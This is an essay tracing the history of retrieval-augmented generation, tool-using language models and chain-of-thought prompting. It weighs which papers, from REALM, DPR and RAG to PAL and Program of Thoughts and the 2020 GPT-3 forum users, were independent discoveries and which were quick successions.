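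p(y|x) = λ × p_kNN(y|x) + (1 − λ) × p_LM(y|x)

Here y is a possible next word and λ is the weight given to the stored examples. On a standard Wikipedia test, using the stored examples lowered perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word, from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training. In another test, a model was trained on 100 million words and word fragments but could look up examples from a set of 3 billion. It did better than a model trained on all 3 billion.

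Khandelwal and colleagues do not cite ORQA and trace their method to earlier models that kept a cache of recent text, so they probably didn't get the idea from Google. Both systems search a large body of text by comparing vectors, but kNN-LM retrieves single next words and cannot use a passage as evidence for an answer. The two papers therefore count as a simultaneous discovery only if the idea is described broadly.

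### How REALM sums over passages

*REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, February 2020) was a sequel to ORQA, and Kenton Lee and Ming-Wei Chang worked on both. It moved retrieval into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from ordinary text. The paper cites kNN-LM and names ORQA as the most direct comparison.

ORQA and REALM both treat the passage as a hidden variable, meaning something that affects the answer but that the training data do not record. REALM does this in four steps:

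1. The retriever gives every passage z a relevance score f(x, z) for the input x and converts the scores into probabilities: p(z|x) = exp f(x, z) ÷ Σ exp f(x, z′), where the sum runs over all passages z′.
2. A second network reads the input together with one passage and calculates p(y|z, x), the probability of the correct output y given that passage.
3. REALM weights each result by the probability of its passage and adds them up: p(y|x) = Σ p(y|z, x) × p(z|x).
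4. Training adjusts both networks to raise p(y|x).

A sum over 13 million passages would take far too long, so REALM includes only the few that the retriever considers most probable.

This sum is what lets the retriever learn without labelled evidence. Each training step pushes a passage's score up or down in proportion to

r(z) = [p(y|z, x) ÷ p(y|x) − 1] × p(z|x)

Suppose the retriever gives two passages probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The reader gives the correct word a probability of 0.1 with the first passage and 0.7 with the second. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34. The formula gives about −0.42 for the first passage and +0.42 for the second, so training shifts the retriever toward the second passage, because the correct word's probability with that passage is higher than the overall 0.34.

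During pre-training, REALM learns to fill in a name or date removed from a sentence. The passage vectors go out of date as the networks learn, so a second program recalculates them all about every 500 steps. When Guu and colleagues made these updates 30 times less frequent, accuracy on their development questions fell from 38.2% to 28.7%. After pre-training, they trained REALM on real questions, with answers copied word for word from a passage. It correctly answered 40.4% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, compared with 33.3% for ORQA.

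### DPR and RAG

In April 2020, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues at Facebook, the University of Washington and Princeton published a simpler retriever, DPR, in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. It was meant to fix two weaknesses in ORQA. ORQA's pretraining task took a lot of computation and used ordinary sentences as poor substitutes for questions, and its passage network never learned from real questions. DPR drops the pretraining task and the hidden variable. It trains two copies of BERT on pairs of questions and relevant passages, using the passages paired with other questions in the same batch as wrong choices.

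A thousand such pairs were enough for DPR to beat keyword search. With the full training set, an answer appeared among its top five passages 65.2% of the time, compared with 42.9% for keyword search. The complete question-answering system scored 41.5% on Natural Questions. Karpukhin and colleagues describe REALM as "concurrently developed". DPR's design supports this, since it responds to ORQA and uses none of what REALM added. However, both that description and the comparison with REALM come from a revised text that also cites later papers.

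The RAG paper followed on 22 May 2020, according to the submission history. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined DPR's retriever to BART, a Facebook model that writes text. RAG uses the same kind of sum as REALM, with the retriever's probabilities as weights, but an answer now consists of a series of pieces of text, y₁, y₂ and so on. This allows two ways of adding up. RAG-Sequence assumes that one passage lies behind the whole answer:

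p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z p(z|x) × Π_i p(y_i | x, z, earlier pieces)

RAG-Token sums over the passages afresh for every piece:

p(y|x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z|x) × p(y_i | x, z, earlier pieces)

Here Π means the terms are multiplied together. Lewis and colleagues illustrate RAG-Token with a question about Ernest Hemingway that mentions two of his novels, each described in a different passage. To see why the order matters, suppose the two passages are equally probable. Given one passage, the model assigns the first title a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and given the other, it does the reverse. Counting each title as one piece, RAG-Sequence gives the pair a probability of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09. RAG-Token gives each title 0.5 and the pair 0.25. RAG-Token can therefore combine facts from several passages more easily, and it did better at writing quiz questions of this kind. RAG-Sequence was slightly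 better on Natural Questions (44.5% against 44.1%).

RAG differs from REALM in three main respects. First, it generates its answer rather than copying it from a passage. On Natural Questions, it answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, while a system that copies would have scored zero. Second, it skips REALM's compute-intensive pre-training because it starts with DPR's trained retriever. Third, it never recalculates the passage vectors, whereas REALM does so during pre-training. When fine-tuned on questions, REALM also keeps these vectors fixed, and both systems adjust only the question side of the retriever.

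To test whether a new document collection could update RAG's answers, Lewis and colleagues asked it about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. With a Wikipedia index from the matching year, RAG's answers were correct for 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong year's index, its accuracy was 12% or less.

### What RAG took from ORQA, REALM and DPR

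The RAG paper, as revised in April 2021, draws on ORQA, REALM and DPR. Lewis and colleagues cite ORQA and REALM for the hidden-variable approach and describe it as the approach "in our work" too. They follow ORQA and DPR in using a Wikipedia snapshot from December 2018, and they reuse the split of questions into training and test sets. They also tried REALM's "null document", an empty passage for cases where retrieval does not help, but dropped it because it did not improve results.

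RAG's most concrete dependence is on DPR. It started with DPR's trained networks and used them to build its index, and Patrick Lewis, Vladimir Karpukhin and Wen-tau Yih worked on both papers. Facebook AI's announcement of the system, *Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describes RAG as the company's own dense-passage retriever combined with BART.

The experiments give some idea of how much RAG gained from each earlier technique it used. On the development questions from Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence scored 44.0. It scored 31.8 when Lewis and colleagues replaced the DPR retriever with keyword search, and 41.2 when they kept the DPR retriever but stopped it from learning further. So training the retriever through the sum over passages, which RAG shares with ORQA and REALM, added about 3 points, while the full learned retriever added about 12 over keyword search.

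The RAG paper's wording also suggests that its team saw REALM and ORQA as earlier work. The DPR paper calls REALM concurrent, but the RAG paper calls REALM and ORQA "recently introduced" and reserves "concurrent work" for a different paper, on storing facts about people and places. Patrick Lewis's recollections also suggest that RAG drew on earlier work. According to WWT's *Partner POV*, an article published by a technology company, the RAG group built on earlier methods and was "inspired by a paper from Google researchers". The article doesn't name the paper. Both ORQA and REALM would fit, and either would mean that the idea of a trained retriever inside the model came at least partly from Google.

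RAG and REALM are poor evidence that a technique would arrive without its first publisher. The RAG team was extending Google's published work, and the team's colleagues had just built the most important component.

### Other generators that read passages

A month before RAG, *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) described SpanSeqGen, which also wrote answers from retrieved passages. It used passages from DPR and reached 42.5% on Natural Questions. Sewon Min had also co-written DPR, and the RAG team thanks her for "productive discussions and advice". SpanSeqGen and RAG have no author in common, so someone who compared only their dates and author lists could mistake them for independent discoveries.

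Izacard and Grave (2020), at Facebook's Paris laboratory, published Fusion-in-Decoder that July in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*. They name SpanSeqGen and RAG as the closest work and take most of their passages from DPR. Their system encodes each passage separately alongside the question, and the part that writes the answer then reads all the encoded passages at once, without treating the passage as a hidden variable. The computation needed for encoding grows in proportion to the number of passages, so the system can use 100 of them.

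| System | Date | Correct answers on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| ORQA | June 2019 | 33.3% |
| REALM | February 2020 | 40.4% |
| DPR | April 2020 | 41.5% |
| SpanSeqGen | April 2020 | 42.5% |
| RAG | May 2020 | 44.5% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | July 2020 | 51.4% |

One result suggests that retrieval-augmented generation did not strictly need the research on learned retrievers. Izacard and Grave reached 44.1% with ordinary keyword search, almost the same as RAG. Keyword search was decades old, and Google had released T5, the model they started from, in October 2019. A team that had never heard of ORQA, REALM or DPR could have built that version, but none is known to have done so, and Izacard and Grave had read all three papers.

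The later reputations of these papers do not follow the order in which they were published. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) places REALM among the first systems to build retrieval into pre-training and credits RAG with popularising retrieval-augmented generation. It adds that much of the current literature uses retrieval after training to make answers more factual, which is closer to RAG than to REALM. The technique has also spread to web search, where it was the subject of a seminar of 39 researchers in September 2025, as Hagen, Mothe and colleagues report in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In NVIDIA's *What Is Retrieval-Augmented Generation, aka RAG?*, Patrick Lewis says his team would have chosen a better name for RAG had they known how widely people would use the work.

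### Search queries and browsers

All these systems searched stored text. The next papers connected language models to the live web, using two quite different designs.

*Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, July 2021) describes the simpler system, developed at Facebook. One model reads a conversation and writes a search query. Ordinary software sends the query to a search engine and fetches the pages, and a second model uses them to write the reply. To train the system, Komeili and colleagues recorded conversations in which one person could search the web before answering. Raters preferred this system to one that searched a stored index, as RAG does. The work clearly builds on earlier retrieval methods, since it uses both RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder.

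OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser. The model makes a series of decisions instead of one. At each step it sees the question, part of the current page and a record of its past actions, then issues a command, such as to search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase or save a quotation. When it ends its browsing, it writes an answer based on the saved quotations.

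A model that operates a browser can leave an unhelpful page, try another query, or follow a link that no search would have turned up, whereas a model that only writes queries depends on what the search engine returns. But learning to use a browser requires far richer training. For WebGPT, OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. It trained a second model on the comparisons to predict which answers people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted rating. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

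OpenAI could have started WebGPT after reading the Facebook paper five months earlier, although the amount of human data makes a late start less likely. In any case, OpenAI took little of the browser design from that paper. Researchers from Stanford and OpenAI had already trained programs to operate web pages in 2017, in the World of Bits project. Nakano and colleagues discuss REALM, RAG and DPR as earlier work, so WebGPT and the Facebook system share those precursors. Both also built on the large pre-trained models that made fluent answers possible.

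In January 2022, Google described LaMDA, a conversation model that can use a search system, a calculator and a translator (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). The model drafts a reply, then sends either a query to the tools or an answer to the user. It can query the tools several times before answering, but it gets back short results and doesn't navigate pages, which puts it somewhere between the other two designs.

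LaMDA appeared five weeks after WebGPT. Google had announced the model in May 2021, before either of the other papers, but had not mentioned the tools. The project relied on thousands of human-written conversations, so it is unlikely to have taken its central idea from a paper published so soon before its own. LaMDA and WebGPT are therefore probably independent of each other as examples of a model trained to decide when and what to search. LaMDA's independence from the Facebook system is less certain, since Google had six months to learn from it.

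DeepMind published two more systems in March 2022. In *Internet-Augmented Language Models through Few-Shot Prompting*, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) gave a language model access to search without further training. They sent each question to Google Search as written and put passages from the results into the prompt with a few worked examples. The model produced many candidate answers from different passages, and the system ranked them. In *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) presented GopherCite, which also used Google Search but learned from human ratings to support each answer with an exact quotation. Raters judged its answers plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions.

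Menick and colleagues compare GopherCite with WebGPT at length. GopherCite came out three months after WebGPT, which is a short time to collect ratings and train a model with 280 billion parameters, so the project had probably begun before then. But the two DeepMind papers shouldn't count as two separate signs that others would have found the technique, because they came from the same company and used the same underlying model, Gopher.

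### Calculators, interpreters and other tools

Language models can also use programs other than search engines. OpenAI trained models to call a calculator in its October 2021 paper introducing GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. LaMDA had a calculator a few months later. In May 2022, two papers turned such examples into a general method.

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas et al., 2022) came from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. It describes a design in which a router reads each request and passes it to the most suitable module, which may be a language model, a calculator, a currency converter or a database. The paper concentrates on extracting the right numbers and operations from an ordinary sentence to pass to the calculator, a step that often goes wrong.

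Just over three weeks later, Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022) of Google published *TALM*. They needed only a few examples of tool use to begin training their model. The model attempts more problems, keeps the tool calls that lead to correct answers, trains on the enlarged collection, and repeats the process. That gap is far too short for TALM to have grown out of MRKL. The two teams independently generalized something that other laboratories had already shown for single tools.

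*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022) combined chain-of-thought prompting with actions and needed hardly any training data. A few worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write a thought about what information is needed, then an action such as looking up a Wikipedia page. The result goes into the prompt, and the model writes its next thought. On questions that require facts from several pages, ReAct alone was slightly less accurate than chain-of-thought prompting (27.4% against 29.4%), and combining the two methods worked best. ReAct alone was more accurate at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%). In a text game set in a house, its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of a system trained on demonstrations.

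The ReAct paper, from Princeton and Google, cites WebGPT and says that, unlike ReAct, it doesn't write out its reasoning between actions and depends on expensive human feedback. ReAct is best described as a new combination of two published ideas. None of the other papers discussed here closely resembled it, although other Google researchers had been giving language models feedback from robots in much the same way.

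The closest pair of papers appeared in November 2022. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, published *PAL* on 18 November. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), including researchers at the University of Waterloo and Google, published *Program of Thoughts Prompting* on 22 November. Both teams noticed that a language model often finds the right way to solve a problem but gets the arithmetic wrong. So they prompted the model to write its steps as a Python program, which an ordinary interpreter ran to get the answer. If a shop has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6, the model only has to write "23 − 20 + 6".

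The two papers also reported almost identical results. Using Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, PAL solved 72.0% of the GSM8K problems and Program of Thoughts solved 71.6%. Nobody could have run and written up these experiments in the four days between the preprints, so neither paper can have come from the other's preprint. It remains possible that the idea was shared in a private conversation. William Cohen, who co-wrote Program of Thoughts, had been a professor for many years at Carnegie Mellon, where PAL was developed, but that is very weak evidence of such a conversation.

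Both teams depended on Codex, chain-of-thought prompting and GSM8K, all of which had been public for less than 18 months. If only one of the teams had published, the technique would have arrived at most a few days later. If OpenAI had not released Codex, both might have had to wait for another model that wrote code equally well.

In February 2023, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) at Meta, Facebook's parent company, published *Toolformer*, which learns to use tools from ordinary text. The model inserts possible tool calls into sentences and the software runs them. The system then checks whether the results make the following words easier to predict. It keeps a call if

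L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the prediction error when the model sees the call and its result, and τ is a threshold. L⁻ is the error without that help, taken as the smaller of two values: the error with no call, and the error with a call but no result. If a calculator's result cuts the error from 2.0 to 0.7 and the threshold is 1.0, the system keeps the call because the improvement is 1.3. The model then trains on the text with the useful calls left in.

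Using tools, the 6.7-billion-parameter Toolformer model solved 40.4% of one set of arithmetic problems, compared with 14.0% for GPT-3, which is about 26 times as large. Schick and colleagues describe TALM as similar in approach but note that it trained its models for particular tasks. Because they acknowledged TALM and published nearly nine months after it, Toolformer is a development of TALM's idea rather than a second discovery of it.

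### Research agents

Between December 2024 and February 2025, several companies released products that browse the web for minutes and then write a report with sources. Google launched Deep Research on 11 December 2024. Before it searches, it proposes a research plan that the user can change. OpenAI released a product with the same name on 2 February 2025 and said it ran on a version of its reasoning model o3 trained by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Perplexity, a search company, followed with its own Deep Research on 14 February, and xAI announced DeepSearch a few days later.

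Launch dates are a worse guide than preprints to when work began, so this case may be less of a multiple than its dates suggest. None of the companies published enough to show when it started. The shared name suggests that OpenAI and Perplexity knew about Google's product by the time they launched. OpenAI had been training models to browse since WebGPT, and the 53 days between Google's launch and its own would be a short time to design, train and test a new one. It had probably started before Google's launch, although the launch may have hurried it.

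At least one project was openly a copy. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave itself 24 hours after OpenAI's launch to build an open version. Its system scored about 55% on GAIA, a test of questions that require several steps and tools, while OpenAI had reported about 67%. Hugging Face had no access to OpenAI's training method, but it could get most of the way to that score with existing models, published agent designs and the knowledge of what OpenAI's product could do.

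### Multiples and quick successions

PAL and Program of Thoughts are the only pair here that clearly counts as a multiple even when the discovery is described narrowly. Their shared technique was also among the easiest to try, since it needed only prompts, an existing model and an interpreter. REALM and DPR are probably a multiple if the discovery is described as a better way to train the kind of retriever that ORQA introduced. MRKL and TALM are probably one too if the discovery is described as a general method for handing work to outside programs. WebGPT and LaMDA are a looser pair, because they have the same purpose but teach the model different behaviour.

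RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder followed soon after ORQA, and Toolformer soon after TALM. The table lists the cited rivals that matter most for each verdict.

| Date | System and team | Main rivals cited | Shared precursors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | ORQA, Google | Keyword-search systems | BERT | Start of the retrieval succession |
| November 2019 | kNN-LM, Stanford and Facebook | Cache models | Transformer models, fast vector search | Probably independent of ORQA, but a different technique |
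| February 2020 | REALM, Google | ORQA, kNN-LM | BERT, ORQA | Sequel by members of the ORQA team |
| April 2020 | DPR, Facebook and universities | ORQA, REALM | BERT, ORQA | Probably independent of REALM, not of ORQA |
| May 2020 | RAG, Facebook and universities | ORQA, REALM, DPR | BERT, BART, DPR | Quick succession |
| July 2020 | Fusion-in-Decoder, Facebook | REALM, DPR, RAG | T5, DPR | Quick succession |
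| July 2021 | Komeili and colleagues, Facebook | RAG, Fusion-in-Decoder | Search engines, BART | Extension of retrieval to the live web |
| December 2021 | WebGPT, OpenAI | REALM, RAG, DPR | GPT-3, search engines | Browser design probably independent |
| January 2022 | LaMDA, Google | Earlier retrieval models | Large language models, search engines | Probably independent of WebGPT |
| March 2022 | GopherCite and Lazaridou and colleagues, DeepMind | WebGPT | Gopher, Google Search | Uncertain, and not independent of each other |
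| May 2022 | MRKL, AI21 Labs, and TALM, Google | Earlier retrieval models | Large language models, earlier use of calculators | Probable multiple of the general method |
| October 2022 | ReAct, Princeton and Google | WebGPT, chain-of-thought prompting | PaLM, a Google language model | New combination without a close twin here |
| November 2022 | PAL, Carnegie Mellon, and Program of Thoughts, Waterloo and Google | Chain-of-thought prompting | Codex, GSM8K | Clear multiple, four days apart |
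| February 2023 | Toolformer, Meta | TALM, LaMDA, PAL | GPT-J, an open language model | Development of TALM's idea |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | Research agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI | No papers to compare | Reasoning models, earlier browsing agents | Google and OpenAI uncertain; later products at least partly a response |

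## Case history of chain-of-thought prompting

PAL, Program of Thoughts and ReAct all built on chain-of-thought prompting, but people disagree about who discovered it. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, credits a team at Google that published the technique in January 2022. The essayist Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, credits early users of GPT-3 in July 2020, some of whom were playing a text adventure game. The two accounts are compatible if the users had the idea and the Google team produced the first convincing evidence for it.

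### Why written steps help

A model such as GPT-3 does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes. If it answers a problem immediately, it has to fit every step into one such computation, whereas writing the steps out turns each one into a small problem. Gwern compares the written text to a working memory, which these models otherwise lack.

The Google paper *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about how many hours a week John spends looking after 10 dogs, if each takes half an hour a day. The model wrote 50 when it had to answer directly. With worked examples in the prompt, it wrote that 10 × 0.5 is 5 hours a day and that 5 × 7 is 35 hours a week.

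Gwern explains the gain with a simple calculation. Suppose a problem has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake spoils the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then

pⁿ

With five independent steps and p = 0.9 for each, the chance that all are correct is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With p = 0.99, it is about 95%, so a modest improvement in each step makes a correct answer much more likely. Gwern suggests that getting the same improvement just by enlarging the model might take more than ten times the scale.

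This calculation assumes that writing a step down makes it more reliable but doesn't explain why. Wei and colleagues tested several explanations on a version of LaMDA, Google's conversation model, with 137 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They used GSM8K, OpenAI's set of school mathematics problems.

| What the prompt led LaMDA to write | Correct answers on GSM8K |
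|---|---|
| The answer alone | 6.5% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% |
| The answer, then the steps | 6.1% |
| The steps in ordinary language, then the answer | 14.3% |

The dots gave the model more computation but no intermediate results to read back, and they made no difference. Steps written after the answer came too late to affect it. Equations failed because many problems were too hard to translate in a single step. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a game and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA calculated 25% of the minutes instead of the points when it could write only an equation, but when it wrote sentences, it worked out that he scored 5 points in the second period and 9 in total.

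Wei and colleagues leave open whether models prompted this way are reasoning, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as far from settled. That question matters less to the history of the technique than the large effect of putting the explanation before the answer. According to Wei and colleagues, other researchers had also got models to explain their answers, but the explanation usually came after the answer. Those researchers were very close to the technique, and some may never have noticed that moving the explanation would help.

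### Training models on written solutions

The idea of having a program reach an answer by explaining its steps predates GPT-3. Wei and colleagues credit Wang Ling and colleagues with pioneering it in 2017. Ling's team trained a model from scratch to solve mathematical word problems through a series of steps in ordinary language. The method needed a large collection of problems with written explanations, which cost far more to produce than questions and answers alone.

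In the autumn of 2021, three groups published related work using models already trained on ordinary text. In September, Gabriel Recchia reported that further training on worked examples let a model calculate remainders in longhand. In October, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GSM8K, which included written solutions to its training problems. GPT-3 solved 33% of the test problems after training on these solutions, and 55% when a second model scored its attempts.

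At the end of November, Maxwell Nye and colleagues, several of them at Google, described "scratchpads", in which models wrote down intermediate results while adding numbers of up to ten digits, evaluating polynomials and working out what a Python program would do. Predicting the result of each line of a program in turn was more accurate than predicting the final output directly.

Training a language model to write out its working was therefore probably a multiple discovery. The papers came out within about three months of one another, and several members of Nye's team had already published research on language models and programs in August. But chain-of-thought prompting was a different technique. People could prompt a model just by typing text into it, without the many solutions and access to the model's weights that training required.

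### The GPT-3 users of July 2020

Nick Walton launched the game AI Dungeon in April 2019, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*. The player types what to do and a language model continues the story. By July 2020 the game had a version called Dragon that ran on GPT-3.

Gwern recounts that GPT-3 failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication, when users asked for the answer directly. Users discovered they could get correct answers by writing a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem step by step. The discovery spread widely among GPT-3 enthusiasts, and Gwern featured it on his page about the model.

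His *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists several of the original posts. Three entries are anonymous threads on the message board 4chan. In one, users talked to a character called Holo, a wise wolf, and in another they used a character called Lilly for arithmetic. Two posts by the user kleptid date from 17 July 2020. Another user, blixt, recommended having GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses. The directory also lists a 2026 article by Reisner titled *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*.

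That title gives the gamers more credit than Gwern does. He credits them and other early users with a prompting trick, whereas today's reasoning models also depend on reinforcement learning. Gwern is not a neutral source, since he had helped to publicise the discovery. But kleptid's posts are 18 months older than the Google paper, so the evidence for an early discovery does not depend on Gwern's memory alone.

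It is harder to tell how many times users independently discovered the technique in 2020. They shared forums and read one another's posts, so kleptid, blixt and the people on 4chan could have found it separately or learned it from one another, and a list of posts by year isn't enough to tell which.

Most users had only a set of successful conversations, which is weak evidence that a method works. Suppose GPT-3 gets a particular kind of multiplication right 10% of the time, however the question is phrased. A user who tries ten phrasings has a 65% chance of getting at least one correct answer, and may post that one and forget the others. The users turned out to be right, but a researcher who saw only their best examples had good reason to doubt them.

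At least one user seems to have gone further and measured performance. The title of a 2020 entry in the directory, by someone named Brockman, mentions a score of 69% on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Such a score is evidence for the technique only when compared with the same model's score without the technique. Wei and colleagues made this comparison for many tasks and several models.

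### From scratchpads to chain-of-thought prompting

In February 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, which argued for going beyond the usual practice of giving a model a few examples. Gwern's directory includes it among writings on the technique. Wei and colleagues cite it in the first version of their paper, which makes it a possible link between GPT-3 enthusiasts and academic researchers. But they cite it only for the point that results depend heavily on a prompt's wording and examples, so the citation does not show that they took the idea of written steps from it.

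The scratchpad paper came closer to chain-of-thought prompting. According to the survey, Nye and colleagues tried having models write out their steps, mainly for programs, both by training the models and by putting a few examples in the prompt. If the discovery is defined as prompting a model with worked steps, Nye's team published it two months before Wei's.

Wei and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 28 January 2022. They wrote eight example problems with solutions in ordinary language and put the same eight in front of every arithmetic question. On GSM8K, the largest LaMDA model's accuracy rose from 6.3% to 14.8%, or to 19.5% when a calculator program redid the arithmetic. GPT-3 had reached 18% with a calculator after training on 500 examples.

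These were large relative gains, but 14.8% was still far below the 55% that OpenAI had achieved with training. In a later version of the paper, Wei and colleagues report their most striking result, from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google had since built. PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from about 18% to 57% when they added the written steps. This narrowly beat OpenAI's trained system, although the prompt contained only eight examples.

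The exact figures are 17.9% and 56.9%, a gain of 39 percentage points. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, by Kojima, Gu and colleagues, gives the second figure as 58.1% in its introduction, but its results table has 56.9%, the same as Wei and colleagues'. PaLM scored 58.6% with a calculator.

The final version of the paper also compares models of different sizes:

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, direct answer | GSM8K, written steps |
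|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3, trained to follow instructions | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3, trained to follow instructions | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Writing out steps made the small models' results worse. Wei and colleagues found that the steps were fluent but illogical. Gwern's formula suggests a possible reason, since a model that gets each step right half the time will solve a five-step problem only 3% of the time. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for gains at about 100 billion parameters, although written steps had already tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion.

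The technique also worked outside arithmetic. PaLM's accuracy at judging whether statements about sport were plausible rose from 80.5% to 95.4%. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose by less than two points. The breadth of these tests is the paper's main addition to the scratchpad work, which had concentrated on programs and calculations.

### "Let's think step by step"

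In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues published a paper that replaced the worked examples with a single instruction, "Let's think step by step". Their method prompts the model twice. The first prompt contains the question and the instruction, and the model responds by writing its steps. The second prompt adds those steps to the first, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", so that the model gives an answer a program can check.

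With a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, the instruction raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. Eight worked examples gave a higher accuracy on GSM8K, 48.7%, but somebody had to write them. On CommonsenseQA, the instruction lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

The paper by Kojima and colleagues was a quick follow-up to Wei's, not an independent discovery. It says that it builds on Wei's paper, and it uses the same eight examples for comparison. Shixiang Gu, a co-author, worked in the same Google research team as Wei. Kojima and colleagues ran most of their GPT-3 experiments in April and May 2022, very soon before publication. Once researchers knew that written steps helped, a few weeks was enough time for somebody to find and test a simpler way to get them.

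| Date | Who | How they got written steps | Links to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Ling and colleagues | Training a model from scratch | Precursor of the later mathematical work |
| July 2020 | AI Dungeon and GPT-3 users | Conversation with a character | Shared forums; no known link to the Google teams |
| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell | Hand-designed prompts | Cited by Wei and Kojima |
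| September 2021 | Recchia | Further training on longhand arithmetic | Cited by Wei |
| October 2021 | Cobbe and colleagues | Further training on written solutions | Extended Ling's work |
| November 2021 | Nye and colleagues | Further training and examples in the prompt | Shared an author with Wei's paper |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues | Eight worked examples in the prompt | Built on Ling, Cobbe and prompting research |
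| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues | One instruction | Built on Wei's paper |

### How independent the discoveries were

The two Google papers are not independent. Maarten Bosma co-wrote both, and Wei and colleagues thank three of Nye's other co-authors, Jacob Austin, Henryk Michalewski and Aitor Lewkowycz, for helpful discussions. Wei's team also depended on OpenAI, which had released GSM8K three months earlier. GSM8K's written solutions also worked as prompts. LaMDA scored nearly 13% when the team replaced its own eight examples with randomly chosen ones from GSM8K, compared with 14.3% with the originals.

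Wei's team may well have discovered the method independently of the users. The paper presents it as a combination of two published ideas: training models on written solutions, and giving a model a few examples in its prompt. That combination does not draw on AI Dungeon, and the paper cites none of the 2020 posts. But academic papers seldom cite message boards, and people at AI companies had good reason to follow what users were doing with GPT-3. The missing citations are therefore only weak evidence that nobody on the team had heard of the trick.

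The first version of Wei's paper appeared 18 months after the posts. If the two were independent, they are a good example of multiple discovery of the basic idea, and Gwern's word "rediscovered" fits this view. If somebody at Google had seen one of the posts, the prompting method was discovered only once. In either case, Kojima's paper should not count as another discovery, and Nye's and Wei's papers should count as one line of work.

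### Having the idea and demonstrating it

The speed of the first discovery suggests that the technique was easy to find once GPT-3 existed. Its users were already getting worked answers by July 2020, the year it came out. They needed no special training, and each attempt took minutes. Many different prompts also work, which makes it easier to find one by chance. When Wei and colleagues had three people write solutions for the same examples, LaMDA's scores on GSM8K ranged from 14.3% to 17.6%, depending on who wrote them. A deliberately terse set still raised the score to 11.1%.

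On some tasks, accuracy depended more on who wrote the prompt. In one, the model had to keep track of a coin that people in a story might or might not flip, and one author's examples produced 99.6% accuracy while another's produced 71.4%. In an early test on reversing a list of five items, two authors could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Someone who started with such a task could easily have concluded that written steps did not help.

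The 18 months between kleptid's posts and Wei's paper are the strongest evidence that the technique was not an immediate consequence of GPT-3. During that time, people who followed GPT-3 forums could use the trick, but most researchers had no controlled test of it. As Merton argued, a discovery can affect other scientists' work only once it reaches them. The idea of chain-of-thought prompting and its convincing demonstration arrived at different times, so each has its own counterfactual delay.

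Chain-of-thought prompting was delayed partly by a lack of good enough models and tests. GSM8K did not exist until October 2021. Wei and colleagues found that the original GPT-3, the version available in 2020, performed about as well as their LaMDA model, so it would probably have solved only around 15% of GSM8K's problems even with written steps. The later version of GPT-3, trained to follow instructions, solved 46.9%. An identical paper published in 2020 would have attracted less attention.

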